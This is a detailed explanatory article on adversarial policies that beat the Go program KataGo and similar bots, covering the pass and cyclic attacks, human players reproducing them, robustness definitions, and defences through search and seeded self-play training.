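Several critics pointed to that paper's statement that players in KataGo's training games did not have to capture stones inside pass-alive territory. A Reddit user, KellinPelrine, asked whether KataGo could have learned to play out these captures if its training had never required them. (Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert, is an author of the later versions of the attack paper but not of the first.) The exemption did not apply, because the victim passed long before its area was provably safe. KataGo's training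 games would also have scored these positions as losses. At least one LessWrong commenter withdrew the objection after looking up the definition of pass-alive.

A more careful critic on LessWrong accepted all this but disputed the claim that KataGo "was trained to be aware of" the technicality. Its training could have taught it the danger in principle, but such positions may have been too rare for it to learn much from them. The critic compared KataGo to a driver on a road full of what look like children, of which one in a thousand is real and the rest are lifelike dummies. A tired driver will eventually hit a real child, though an alert one will notice that something is wrong and check. The critic thought KataGo should not be retrained for this attack, just as nobody would redesign driving lessons for that road, because the network would have to use some of its capacity on absurd positions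 or else become annoyingly slow to pass.

The researchers have the stronger argument about the rules. The victim's network received the ruleset as an input and could have captured the dead stones first without losing anything, yet it still predicted a huge win, so it misjudged the game it was playing. The courtesy setting can't explain the mistake, because the team kept it off in all their own training and test games. FAR AI's project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, concedes that KataGo's confidence is "in a way" right, since it could easily have captured most of the stones.

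The objection about search is much stronger. The first version of the paper claimed a win rate above 80 percent against a victim with 64 visits, which it rated at about 3563, among the world's top 20 players. Another version of the abstract, for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, claimed only "over 50%" against a victim using a "near-superhuman" amount of search. According to a commenter on LessWrong, KataGo's creator David Wu tried to reproduce the result and found that the network would pass when it played without search but stopped passing with "even a tiny amount of search".

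In the second version, which came out by the end of November, Wang and colleagues repeated their tests with settings closer to those of real matches. The attack failed in these tests at 32 visits or more, so the original claim about 64 visits no longer held. The attack still worked against KataGo's network without search, which plays like a weak professional, but hardly anyone uses KataGo that way. The pass attack therefore shows that a network can play at a professional level and still have a weakness that takes little compute to find, but it does not show that a superhuman program has such a weakness.

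The first version acknowledged some of these limits. It said that the attack would not carry over to a game like chess, where checkmate ends the game. It also said that programs with search were much harder to exploit, and that search might be a viable defence.

People also disagreed about how new the result was. A critic on Twitter, quoted on LessWrong, said it was textbook knowledge that naive self-play can produce exploitable players. The researchers answered that most of the machine-learning experts they had asked expected the attack to fail. They wrote in the paper that, as far as they knew, nobody had noticed this weakness in KataGo before, but people had found similar ones in other bots. A former OGS moderator recalled a cheater who had learned, a couple of years earlier, to provoke a bot into passing too soon and did so from several accounts. The moderator shut down the affected bots,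 which were back within days because the fix was fairly easy.

### The pass-alive patch

Wang and colleagues fixed the problem with a hard-coded rule. After the victim's search finishes, the patch sets the probability of passing to zero unless the victim has no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory. The patched program must therefore keep playing until its territory is provably safe.

The patch uses the definition of pass-alive territory in KataGo's rules. For Black, this is a region without black stones where every black group on the border is pass-alive and at most one point is not next to a black stone. The second condition ensures that White can't live inside. White would need two eyes, and a point next to a black stone that can't be captured can never be a white eye, so at most one eye could form. The patch reuses a KataGo function that calculates these areas with an algorithm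 David Benson published in 1976.

The pass adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched network without search, and all 1,600 in another test, which confirmed that it had been winning only because its victim passed. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly. The patched network won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 when both had 2,048 visits, a loss of about 30 Elo points in each case.

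The patched program is tedious to play against because it keeps playing long after the game is decided. Its games against the pass adversary averaged 421 moves, compared with 95 before the patch and about 211 in professional play. A more basic limitation is that the patch relies on human understanding of the mistake and an exact algorithm for detecting when passing is safe. Self-play is appealing largely because it can work where nobody has such knowledge.

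The patch also created a new weakness, because sometimes the right move in Go is to pass. In a seki, two opposing groups without two eyes share their last liberties, and whichever side plays there first loses its group, so both players leave the area alone. Once the patched program runs out of other moves, it has to play there, because the shared liberties are not pass-alive territory and it is not allowed to pass.

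Wang and colleagues give an example with a seki in one corner, where only two shared points remain. Both networks play Black with 128 visits. The unpatched June 2022 network passes and wins by 8.5 points. The patched network has to fill one of the two points, so White can fill the other, capture Black's stones and win by 25.5 points. The team found this flaw by training another adversary against the patched network, starting from the weights of an early KataGo network instead of random ones. This adversary consistently beat the patched network by setting up such positions, but it lost to the unpatched network, which could pass.

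The main training run against the patched program, which also started from random weights, produced the cyclic adversary. This adversary captures large cyclic groups and beats KataGo with or without the patch.

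## The cyclic attack

A cyclic group is a set of connected stones of one colour that forms a closed loop around other stones. The cyclic adversary leads KataGo into building such a group, surrounds it and captures it. KataGo usually predicts a win until just before the capture, because its network badly overestimates the safety of cyclic groups.

### How the trap works

Suppose the victim plays Black and the adversary plays White. White first places a small group of stones in an area where Black is stronger. Black surrounds these stones, as most good players would, and the surrounding stones link up into a ring. White then builds a looser ring around the outside, which cuts the black ring off from the rest of Black's stones. The black ring, now between two white groups, still has many liberties, but White can fill them one at a time and capture the ring unless it can make two eyes.

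For most of this time, Black can escape by connecting the ring to a safe group, capturing part of White's outer ring, or capturing the stones inside and using the space for eyes. Any of these may take only a move or two, so White has to close off the escapes before Black starts to defend. Wang and colleagues point out that White must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

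A single capture can decide the game because it affects the score so much. Suppose the black ring has 40 stones and the white group inside takes up 12 points. All 52 points would be Black's if Black captured the inner group, but they go to White if White captures the ring. That is a swing of 104 points, so a victim that was 60 points ahead ends up 44 behind.

The LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, from early 2023, explains how human players can carry out the attack. It advises them to start filling the ring's liberties even if they seem certain to lose the race, because the program will play elsewhere instead of defending. The program's moves at this stage are often small and slack, like those AlphaGo played when it was far ahead. The player still needs solid basic skills to keep the ring from breaking out and to answer any serious threats.

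### One game, move by move

In FAR AI's *Game analysis*, Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, follows a typical game in detail. The victim was the June 2022 network with the pass-alive patch, playing Black with 1,600 visits against the adversary's 600. The adversary was a late version, taken after 498 million of its eventual 545 million training steps (a running count of the data its network had learned from).

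White played poorly from the start. By move 9, the victim estimated its chance of winning at over 90 percent, and Pelrine agreed that a human in the victim's position in a high-level match would also have had a large advantage.

At move 20, White began to build a square four, a group whose only eye space is a two-by-two square. That space is too compact to yield two eyes against correct play, so players normally count the group as dead. Elsewhere, White stayed close to the edges, mostly on the second and third lines, and let Black dominate the centre. Pelrine suspects that this helps the adversary later, because a victim that is so strong in the centre tends to leave White's moves there unanswered.

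At move 74, White started using its dead stones to set up the trap. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounded the black stones in the top left, which by then formed an isolated ring.

Black could still have saved the ring at move 189, for example by playing at the point labelled A in the published diagram, and would then have won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks any human who normally played at the victim's level would have found such a move easily, and even someone with a few months' experience might have. The victim played elsewhere, after which nothing could save the ring. (The commentary at one point attributes move 189 to the adversary, but Black makes the odd-numbered moves.) The game continued for another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

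Another game on the same page shows how abruptly the victim's evaluation can change. Here the victim was the unpatched network, playing White with 4,096 visits. Its estimated chance of winning was 91 percent at move 248 and less than 1 percent on its next turn. The estimate was back above 99 percent by move 254, fell below 1 percent again at move 266, returned to 99 percent at move 268, and dropped for good at move 272, one move before the adversary captured the group. The two sides were fighting a ko, which can change a group's prospects from one move to the next, but the adversary's estimate changed much more gradually.

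In most games, the victim's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 percent for a long time and then drops suddenly, often only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues also averaged the prediction errors of the 4,096-visit network across games that the adversary won. The errors stayed well above their self-play level until about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

### How often it works

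The final version of the adversary, playing with 600 visits, had the following results against the June 2022 network:

| Victim | Victim's visits | Adversary's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the pass-alive patch | No search | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% |
| Without the patch | No search | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |
| With the pass-alive patch | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Without the patch | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% |

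With 4,096 visits, the network is far stronger than any human. The results without the patch show that the adversary does not rely on the seki weakness the patch created. The difference between 95.7 and 97.3 percent is small enough that it could be due to chance. The adversary still won most of its games when the victim had ten million visits.

The adversary usually wins or loses by a large margin. In the ten games against the patched network with 4,096 visits shown in FAR AI's *Cyclic attack*, the adversary won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. It gives up so much of the board while preparing the trap that it has little left if the capture fails.

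To see why the attack sometimes fails, the team's expert looked at ten games that an adversary had lost to the patched network with 1,600 visits. In every game, the adversary had managed to set up a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four games it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it played elsewhere and let the victim save the group. One reason was that A-MCTS-S++ does not model the victim's search, so it predicted that the victim would keep ignoring the danger and treated the capture as less urgent than it was. The more accurate A-MCTS-R found the right move in these positions.

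In the other six games, the victim broke out of the encirclement by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another group. It may not have detected the threat, since the same moves would have been natural ways to finish a game it was already winning comfortably.

Against the patched network with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits. Searching beyond 600 did not help and may have hurt. Ordinary Go programs get steadily stronger with more search, so the attack seems to depend more on what the adversary's network has learned than on looking further ahead.

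The attack also needs a big enough board. Against the unpatched network with 8,192 visits, the adversary set up rings and won games only on boards of at least 12 by 12. Simple hand-written programs could not replace the adversary, because those that had sometimes beaten the unpatched network hardly ever beat the patched one, even when it played without search.

### How the strategy changed in training

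The adversary began capturing rings only later in training. The team's expert sampled five games against each of four patched victims at intervals of about a tenth of the training run. Three of the victims played without search: the weak network that began the curriculum, a stronger one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and the June 2022 network. The fourth was the June 2022 network with 4,096 visits. Every sampled game that the adversary won was won through a key capture that the victim had misjudged.

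The adversary's early wins followed no strategy that humans could recognize. It quickly learned to beat the weakest network, which often misjudged liberties, but improved slowly against the others.

By around 220 million steps, the adversary was consistently beating the two stronger networks without search. It let the victim build one very large group with few liberties, and surrounded that group with kos and single white stones in atari. The victim often then filled one of its own last two liberties to keep two groups connected, which allowed the adversary to capture everything on the next move. In one published example, the victim, playing Black, could have saved its main group by giving up some stones at the bottom, but it tried to keep them all and lost the entire right side of the board. Before the capture, both sides played a few moves on the left, and Black missed several more chances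 to escape.

At this stage, the large group was sometimes a ring, but more often not. The attack won almost no games when the network used 4,096 visits. The victim could usually save the group, or the important part of it, until the move before the capture, so even a moderate search could detect the danger.

Meanwhile, the weakest network became harder to beat. The expert attributes this to its habit of playing many unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, as human beginners do. With so many white stones in atari, some of those moves captured a stone and happened to save the large group. The network still lost a fair number of games, so it evidently had not learned to recognize the trap.

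From around 270 million steps, the adversary mainly targeted rings, but it still struggled against victims with search until nearly 500 million steps. The expert thinks the important change was in the number of moves between the victim's last chance to save the group and the capture. Successful attacks against 4,096 visits seemed to need a gap of at least three moves, and many earlier attacks had a shorter one. The gap grew towards the end of training, so the victim had to look further ahead to find the danger in time. This account comes from one expert's reading of roughly 200 games, but it fits the curriculum, in which the adversary faced victims that used more and more search.

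### A weak player that beats strong programs

Even after all this training, the adversary played ordinary Go badly, losing to the novice on the team and ranking around 17 kyu on KGS. Amateur ranks on that server run from 30 kyu for a complete beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 9 dan. The adversary's KGS opponents also included other bots, and Wang and colleagues report that the cyclic attack worked in some of those games, so the same account was beating strong programs while losing to novices.

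The team also matched the adversary against two open-source programs it had not faced in training. The adversary won 8 of 132 games, or 6.1 percent, against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits, and 5 of 142, or 3.5 percent, against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. With so few wins, the true rates could be from about 3 to 12 percent for Leela Zero and 1 to 8 percent for ELF OpenGo. At these settings, both programs usually beat the June 2022 network when it uses 128 visits, roughly the number at which it becomes superhuman.

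These win rates are low, but ordinary playing strength can't explain them. In the comments under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers calculated that a player who won 3.5 percent of games against the top-ranked human would have an Elo rating of about 3245, within the world's top 250. The adversary is far below that level and won by capturing rings. Two of its wins against Leela Zero, shown on FAR AI's *Transfer* page, were by 354.5 and 367.5 points. Adjusted for komi, these scores mean that the adversary owned all 361 points at the end of both games. Such scores were possible because the team had switched off resignation.

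The adversary was at a disadvantage in these matches because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. It had probably also come to depend on the moves KataGo tends to play. While it sets up the trap, it needs the victim to choose certain moves from many that look about equally good, and a different program may choose others and escape by accident.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, provided more direct evidence in the same comments. He had tested positions by hand on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent imitation of AlphaZero. All three programs badly misjudged the cyclic groups, as KataGo did. An adversary trained against one of these programs would therefore probably win far more often.

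### Kellin Pelrine's wins

Pelrine studied the adversary's game records and then used the attack himself, without computer help during play. He is a 6-dan amateur, one level below the top amateur rank and well short of a professional.

Pelrine's main opponent was JBXKata005, a customised KataGo bot on KGS that had no connection to the research team. It was ranked 9 dan and was the strongest bot available on the server at the time. The published accounts of these games do not give its visit count. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. According to FAR AI, he also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Fifteen games are a small sample, although 14 wins would be unlikely if his true win rate were below about 68 percent.

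He then won games in which the bot had a handicap of three, five or nine extra stones, placed on the board before his first move. A top human player given nine stones would almost never lose to anyone, human or program.

Pelrine also won a game against KataGo with 100,000 visits and another against Leela Zero with 100,000. The KataGo network was a newer one that Wu had trained for a tournament, and FAR AI expected it to be at least as strong as the June 2022 network. In a longer series against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits, he won 6 of 9 games. His published wins follow much the same timetable:

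| Opponent | Inner group or frame in place | Ring surrounded | Opponent resigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | Move 36 | Move 122 | Move 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | Move 61 | Move 156 | Move 199 |
| JBXKata005, no handicap | Move 41 | Move 133 | Move 237 |
| JBXKata005, nine-stone handicap | Move 38 | Move 141 | Move 227 |

Pelrine's game against KataGo shows how an attacker can lure the program into completing a ring. By move 95, he had created a position in which KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its ring. KataGo lost only because it failed to protect the ring later.

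In the nine-stone game, the bot's handicap stones surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the start, which made the attack somewhat harder to set up. His outer ring had so many holes that the bot could easily have made a living group inside it or captured some key stones, but it did neither. In the even game against the same bot, the bot's ring was already beyond saving at move 189, although it still had several liberties, and the bot played nearly 50 more moves before resigning.

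Pelrine did much better against Leela Zero than the adversary had. Part of the difference may come from the search budget, since Leela Zero had up to 40,000 visits against the adversary and 4,096 in Pelrine's nine-game series. A human who understands the plan can also adapt it to the opponent's play, while the adversary had learned what worked against KataGo.

### The reaction, and wins by other players

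The news reached a wider public in February 2023 through the Financial Times article *Man beats machine at Go in human victory over AI*. The article explained that a computer had found the flaw but that Pelrine had played without direct computer support. It also said that most widely used AI systems, including ChatGPT, share the weakness, but games of Go can't establish such a broad claim. Pelrine told the newspaper that the tactic was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn, and Mezha.Media repeated the remark.

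Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, told the Financial Times that people had been "far too hasty" to credit machines with superhuman intelligence. Adam Gleave, another co-author, suggested that the programs had seen too few similar games in training because players rarely use the tactic.

The coverage did not always make clear which program Pelrine had beaten. The first post in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023), a Go forum thread, congratulated him but complained that the article was ambiguous on this point. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board* identified the opponent in all 15 games as KataGo, without mentioning that it was a customised bot.

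People also argued about who deserved the credit. A commenter under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objected that humans had merely carried out a strategy a computer had found with a great deal of computation. The post's author replied that chess players routinely prepare with computers, and nobody says the computer won the game. The commenter still thought the case was borderline if the preparation included millions of queries to a copy of the opponent.

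This matters for comparing humans with machines, but less for judging how robust the programs are. During the games, Pelrine had no access to his opponents' weights or network outputs. Someone could therefore find an attack on an open-source program and use it against another that they can't inspect.

As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness in KataGo before. By the time the final version of the paper came out in 2023, people outside the team had used the attack to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt. A video also showed Golaxy, another Chinese program, misjudging test positions with cyclic groups. That is weaker evidence than a win, because an attacker still has to create such a position from an empty board.

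## What counts as a robust Go program, and whether more search makes one

To judge whether a remedy for the cyclic attack works, we need a standard for success. Zero exploitability is too strict, because only perfect play achieves it. Researchers often call an image classifier robust if no change to the image below a small, fixed size alters its answer. Go has no obvious equivalent, since a single stone can decide the game. Tseng and colleagues therefore proposed three definitions in a paper at the 2025 AAAI conference on AI. The first compares the program with a human, the second measures how much compute it takes to train an adversary, and the third measures how much the program benefits from extra search.

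### Human robustness

A program is human-robust in a given environment if, roughly, it plays better at its worst than a human does on average. More precisely, an all-knowing observer could never improve the program's results by handing some of its decisions to a human of ordinary skill. The program fails if, at any point, such a human without hindsight would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better outcome than the program would alone.

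A game that Kellin Pelrine analysed move by move shows how the test works. KataGo, playing with 1,600 visits, missed its last chance to save its ring at move 189. If the observer had handed that move to a decent amateur, the amateur would have saved the ring and KataGo could have finished the game itself. KataGo is therefore not human-robust. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can defend against their attacks virtually every time. In the cyclic attacks they illustrate, the amateur only has to capture the adversary's stones inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring, since the inner group has few liberties and cannot escape.

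The test would not work without the observer. If the human had to choose when to step in, they would need either to foresee KataGo's mistakes, which hardly anyone can do, or to play better than KataGo throughout the game, which nobody can do because it is usually far stronger than they are. Giving the human full hindsight would make the test too easy, because they would have seen what the bad move led to. The observer is a compromise, who knows when the program is about to go wrong but does not explain why. Being asked to move is still a hint, as it is in a chess puzzle, but it would hardly matter in this game because the right move was so easy to find.

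The other conditions also have a purpose:

- "Ordinary skill" comes from patent law, where it means normal knowledge of a field without genius. One can define stricter or looser versions by replacing the ordinary player with a beginner, a professional or a world champion.
- "Consistently" excludes lucky guesses, which a coin flip could match.
- "Intentionally" excludes good moves made for bad reasons. Some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which happens to stop an adversary from using those stones later. They lose this protection once they learn that the captures are unnecessary.
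- "Substantially better" means winning instead of losing. A stricter test could also count a change of more than five points in the final score.

In Go, the environment is the set of opponents the program might face. Tseng and colleagues include every opponent that someone could train with a reasonable amount of compute and gray-box access to the program. They exclude environments they call pathological, which contain opponents that would make the test meaningless. For example, a much stronger program could beat KataGo but resign as soon as it detects a human making the moves. Any human who took over from KataGo would win, so KataGo would fail the test, as would any other program that a real computer could run.

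The definition may still be stricter than it looks. Every amateur occasionally overlooks a simple capture that most other amateurs would see, so if the observer can foresee these slips, ordinary humans are not human-robust either. But KataGo fails much more often, since the original cyclic adversary exploited its weakness in 97 percent of games against the June 2022 network with 4,096 visits.

### The cost of an attack

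Training-compute robustness is the smallest amount of compute that would be enough to train a successful adversary. Suppose a program π spends a fixed amount of compute *I* on each move. Its robustness at level *p* is

$$R_p(\pi)=\min_{A\in\mathcal{T}}\left\{\,C(A)\;:\;\Pr[\pi_A\text{ beats }\pi]\ge 1-p,\;\; I(\pi_A)\le I\,\right\}$$

𝒯 is the set of possible ways to train an adversary, *A* is one of them, *C(A)* is the compute it uses, and π_A is the adversary it produces. The last condition stops the adversary from winning just by searching longer than the victim.

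Since nobody can try every training method, experiments can only give upper bounds on robustness. After 750 GPU-days of training, the cyclic adversary was winning most of its games against the patched June 2022 network with 4,096 visits. That network's robustness at the 50 percent level is therefore at most 750 GPU-days, or about 3.5 percent of Tseng and colleagues' later estimate of its training compute. At the 5 percent level, the adversary has to win 95 percent of its games, and the bound rises to 2,223 GPU-days, or about 10 percent of that estimate.

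These attacks meet the limit on compute per move because only about half of the adversary's 600 visits run the victim's large network, and the rest run the adversary's own much smaller one. The pass adversary also used 600 visits, but its victim did not search, so strictly speaking the 20.4 GPU-days spent training the pass adversary don't count as a bound under this definition.

A program's robustness at the 50 percent level can never exceed the compute used to train it, because an attacker could repeat the training and get an equally strong program that wins half the games. An attacker who can see the weights can copy the program without any training, so its robustness at this level is zero. The measure is therefore only informative if the attacker has limited access, as in these experiments.

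Expressing the compute needed for an attack as a share of the victim's training compute makes different programs easier to compare, but it can mislead. If two equally vulnerable programs take the same compute to attack, the one that took twice as much compute to train will look half as robust.

### Benefiting from more time

Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which a program's win rate against an adversary rises as the program gets more compute per move. If there are several adversaries, the measure is the lowest of these rates. The idea is that a robust program should be able to correct its mistakes when it has time to check its moves. Tseng and colleagues describe this idea as more speculative than the other two.

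One way to test whether a Go program is robust is to give it more search and compare how quickly its results improve against an adversary and against a copy of itself whose search budget stays fixed. Extra search quickly gives the program an advantage over the copy. If its results against the adversary improve much more slowly, the program is not robust in this sense.

A program can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Without search, the June 2022 network lost to the pass adversary by passing too soon, a mistake that a careful amateur who knew the scoring rules would not have made. The network was therefore not human-robust, but it benefited quickly from search against that adversary, since 32 visits were enough to stop the attack. Tseng and colleagues saw a similar pattern when two of their later adversaries played defended networks.

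Conversely, a program could be human-robust but have low training-compute robustness. This would happen if it made only mistakes that are too subtle for an ordinary human to correct, but an adversary trained with little compute could learn to exploit them. The amateurs who checked losing moves for Lan and colleagues found that mistakes this subtle do occur.

### Is a program superhuman if people can beat it?

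The June 2022 network with 4,096 visits is rated far above any human, yet it is not human-robust. People disagree about whether to call such a program superhuman. The LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* takes the strict view in its title. An earlier version described Go as "unsolved", but commenters objected that a game is solved only when the result of perfect play is known, which had never been true of Go. The author then changed the title.

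The author compares KataGo with the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. A computer could surely find flaws in Carlsen's play, but the author expects that only another top grandmaster could exploit them, whereas the cyclic adversary plays Go badly and still beats KataGo. The author concedes, however, that if a computer discovered two opening moves that gave Carlsen a stroke, nobody who played them could claim to have beaten him at chess.

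Another commenter expected that Carlsen would have an answer ready if he kept playing an opening with a known refutation. A human champion can learn from a loss, while KataGo's weights stay frozen. Repeated losses are a fair measure of a frozen program's reliability, but less so of how well humans and programs play when both have time to adapt.

A commenter also asked whether Pelrine had beaten a weakened KataGo, since his opponent used 100,000 visits and the adversary's opponent used up to ten million. The answer was that KataGo with 100,000 visits is still strongly superhuman, "unless exploited by someone who knows its weakness".

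The researchers kept calling Go programs "superhuman" but began to qualify the word. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) applies it to programs that the team's strategy consistently beats. Adam Gleave later told Scientific American that the team had started to say "typically superhuman". David Wu, KataGo's creator, said that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

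Wu's wording fits the evidence best. KataGo's rating predicts its results against people who play ordinary Go, and the cyclic attack gives no reason to doubt those predictions. Losing to prepared humans therefore does not make KataGo weaker than humans in general. The losses do refute the stronger claim that no human can beat it, and they count despite the preparation because competitive players normally prepare for their opponents.

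### Matches at a million visits and beyond

Search is an obvious remedy to try, because it needs no retraining. With unlimited search, a program could follow every line of play to the end and would never make a mistake. Wang and colleagues tested how far a realistic amount would go by matching their final cyclic adversary, which used 600 visits, against the unpatched June 2022 network:

| Victim's visits | Search threads | Games | Adversary's win rate | 95% confidence interval |
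|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10,000,000 | 1,024 | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

More search clearly helped, although the last two results come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Ten million visits is already impractical for most purposes, because it takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. It is also more than a hundred times what ELF OpenGo used to beat four top professionals.

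The largest search may also have been weaker than its visit count suggests. KataGo can save time by exploring the tree in several parallel threads, but this makes a search with the same number of visits less effective. Tseng and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that each extra thread lowers playing strength by about 2 Elo points once a search exceeds 5,000 visits. For 1,024 threads, the loss would be about 2,000 points. The rule probably doesn't hold that far, but the ten-million-visit match is still a less reliable test than the one at 4,096 visits.

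### Does the victim understand more, or does the adversary do worse?

A lower win rate for the adversary does not prove that search improved the victim's judgement. Wang and colleagues list three other possible explanations.

One is that the adversary's predictions get worse, because it assumes the victim plays without search. An older version of the adversary lost some of its games when it made this assumption, but won every game when it simulated the victim's full search.

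The million-visit match also supports this explanation. The adversary lost nine of the 50 games, but in five of those it had trapped a ring and reached a winning position before making a mistake that let the victim escape. Counting its 41 wins, it had a winning position in at least 46 games, or 92 percent. Much of the victim's improvement therefore came from the adversary's mistakes.

The victim's style of play may also change with more search, so that the adversary faces an opponent unlike those it trained against. Finally, a victim that searches more may form fewer rings without getting better at judging them. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and is therefore less likely to eat a poisonous one, whether or not they can recognise it.

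To reduce the influence of these factors, the team tested the victim on single positions. Their Go expert took ten games that the victim, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an older adversary trained against victims with at most 256 visits. The expert chose games in which the right and wrong moves were fairly clear, and found the victim's last chance to win in each. The team then gave the victim more search and checked which move it ranked first. Some moves were inconclusive, usually because they made a threat that the opponent had to answer, which only postponed the decision.

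Researchers later repeated the test on six positions in which the adversary's trap was unusually short, with only three moves between the victim's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself.

| Victim's visits | Ten positions: correct | Inconclusive | Wrong | Six short traps: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
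| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The zeros in the top row are not new evidence, because the team chose positions in which the victim had already gone wrong at 1,600 visits. The improvement in the rows below is evidence that more search helps the victim judge these positions, since the adversary's predictions and the victim's style can't affect the result here. In the last of the six short traps, the victim still chose a wrong move with a million visits but found a correct one with 2.5 million.

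### Deeper traps

Wang and colleagues measured how much deeper the fully trained adversary's traps were by comparing 25 of its wins against a victim using ten million visits with 25 of the older adversary's wins against a victim using 1,600. In each game, they counted the moves from the victim's last chance to the capture of the ring. The average was 8.4 moves for the fully trained adversary and 6.4 for the older one, a difference that would arise by chance only about 1.4 percent of the time. None of the traps that beat the ten-million-visit victim was shorter than five moves.

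Selection could explain part of this difference, because a victim that searches more will escape the shorter traps, and those games drop out of the sample of adversary wins. Wang and colleagues think this effect is small because the adversary still won most of its games.

Two extra moves can make a trap much harder to find. The victim's value head gives little warning of the capture, so the search has to get close to it to detect the danger. Suppose each move in the right sequence gets a tenth of the visits that reach the position before it. Then about one visit in a million reaches the end of a six-move sequence, and about one in a hundred million reaches the end of an eight-move sequence. The real proportions vary by position, but the number of visits needed grows exponentially with the length of the trap.

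The team's most extreme test used five positions from randomly chosen games that the adversary had won against a victim with a million visits. Each position was again the victim's last chance to win. Given a billion visits, a thousand times more search, the victim still chose a losing move in all five. Because these positions came only from games the victim had lost, the result does not give a win rate at a billion visits.

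### How slowly search helps

The match results also allow a rough comparison with how quickly KataGo normally improves. As the victim's search grew from 4,096 to ten million visits, the adversary's win rate fell from 97.3 percent to 72 percent. On the Elo scale, its lead shrank from 623 points to 164. That is a drop of 459 points over slightly more than eleven doublings of search, or about 41 points per doubling.

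Search helps much more in ordinary play than against the adversary. Wang and colleagues estimate that the original KataGo network gains 834 points between 1,600 and 80,000 visits, or about 148 points per doubling. If the victim had improved at that rate against the adversary, it would have won more than 99 percent of games at ten million visits instead of 28 percent. The comparison is imperfect, because the benefit of search may shrink at very high visit counts and the extra threads reduce strength somewhat. Even so, the gap suggests that the June 2022 network lacks inference-compute robustness. Tseng and colleagues reached the same conclusion about their defended networks by comparing each with a copy of itself.

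Search is therefore a useful partial defence, but no practical amount of it is enough for this network. If the trend of 41 points per doubling of visits continued, the victim would need about 160 million visits to win half its games against the adversary. At the speed Wang and colleagues cite for consumer hardware, each move would take more than 16 hours.

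## Training KataGo on positions from known attacks

More search only partly protects KataGo, so its creator, David Wu, tried to correct the network itself. In mid-December 2022, he set a small share of KataGo's self-play games to start from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. Tseng and colleagues call this positional adversarial training. The training made KataGo nearly immune to the adversaries whose games supplied the positions. But researchers trained new adversaries against the patched networks from May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024, and each time the cyclic attack worked again.

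### Seeding self-play with cyclic groups

Cyclic groups are rare in ordinary self-play, so the network gets little training in evaluating them. A seeded game starts with a cyclic group on the board but is otherwise ordinary self-play, without the adversary.

Wu chose the positions by hand from games that the cyclic adversary had played during its training and evaluation. In a chat message that Wang and colleagues reprint, he described spending several hours on contrastive examples, which show the same group with different numbers of liberties. A ring might win a capturing race against the stones around it with six liberties but would lose with four. A network trained on both versions must learn to count liberties, rather than treating every ring as doomed, as it might if it saw only losing ones.

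Other examples dealt with eyes. An eye is false if the stones around it are not securely connected, because the opponent can threaten some of them and force the owner to fill the eye. In a ring, those stones may be connected through the rest of the ring, so an eye that looks false can be real.

Some positions also came with a hint, which is a good move that the network might overlook. *Experimental Neural Nets*, the notes to a release of KataGo networks, explains that KataGo adds noise at a hinted move to guarantee that the search examines it more deeply. This helps because the network learns little from a position if neither side ever tries the move that captures the ring.

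Wu estimated that about 0.08 percent of self-play games would involve these positions, and wondered whether "that tiny rate" would have any effect. He later added other cyclic positions that online players had found. In a comment under the LessWrong post then titled *Go has been un-solved*, he put the share at a few tenths of a percent.

### The Flying Dagger precedent

Seeding had already helped KataGo with a difficult opening called the Flying Dagger. This joseki (a standard sequence of moves in a corner) is associated with the professional Mi Yuting and has many branches, some of which require an unusual move to avoid a serious disadvantage. According to the forum post *Flying dagger tesujis*, some of these lines are blind spots even for Go programs that train without special help.

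KataGo's developers trained experimental networks in which 5 to 10 percent of the data came from games seeded with outside positions, partly to improve their play in the Flying Dagger opening. Wang and colleagues report that adding a large collection of variations to the training solved the problem in KataGo. Tseng and colleagues trained a network without these positions, and the professional Ryan Li beat it by playing the Flying Dagger and taking an early lead. FAR AI reports that the network won a rematch in which Li agreed to avoid that opening.

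By December 2023, about 14 percent of KataGo's self-play games started from custom positions that rarely arise in normal self-play. Cyclic positions were only a small part of this collection.

The Flying Dagger is an easier target for this method than the cyclic attack. It starts the same way each time and takes place in a corner, so developers can collect most of the important variations. In the cyclic attack, the attacker can build a ring in many shapes and in different parts of the board.

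### Attacks on three patched networks

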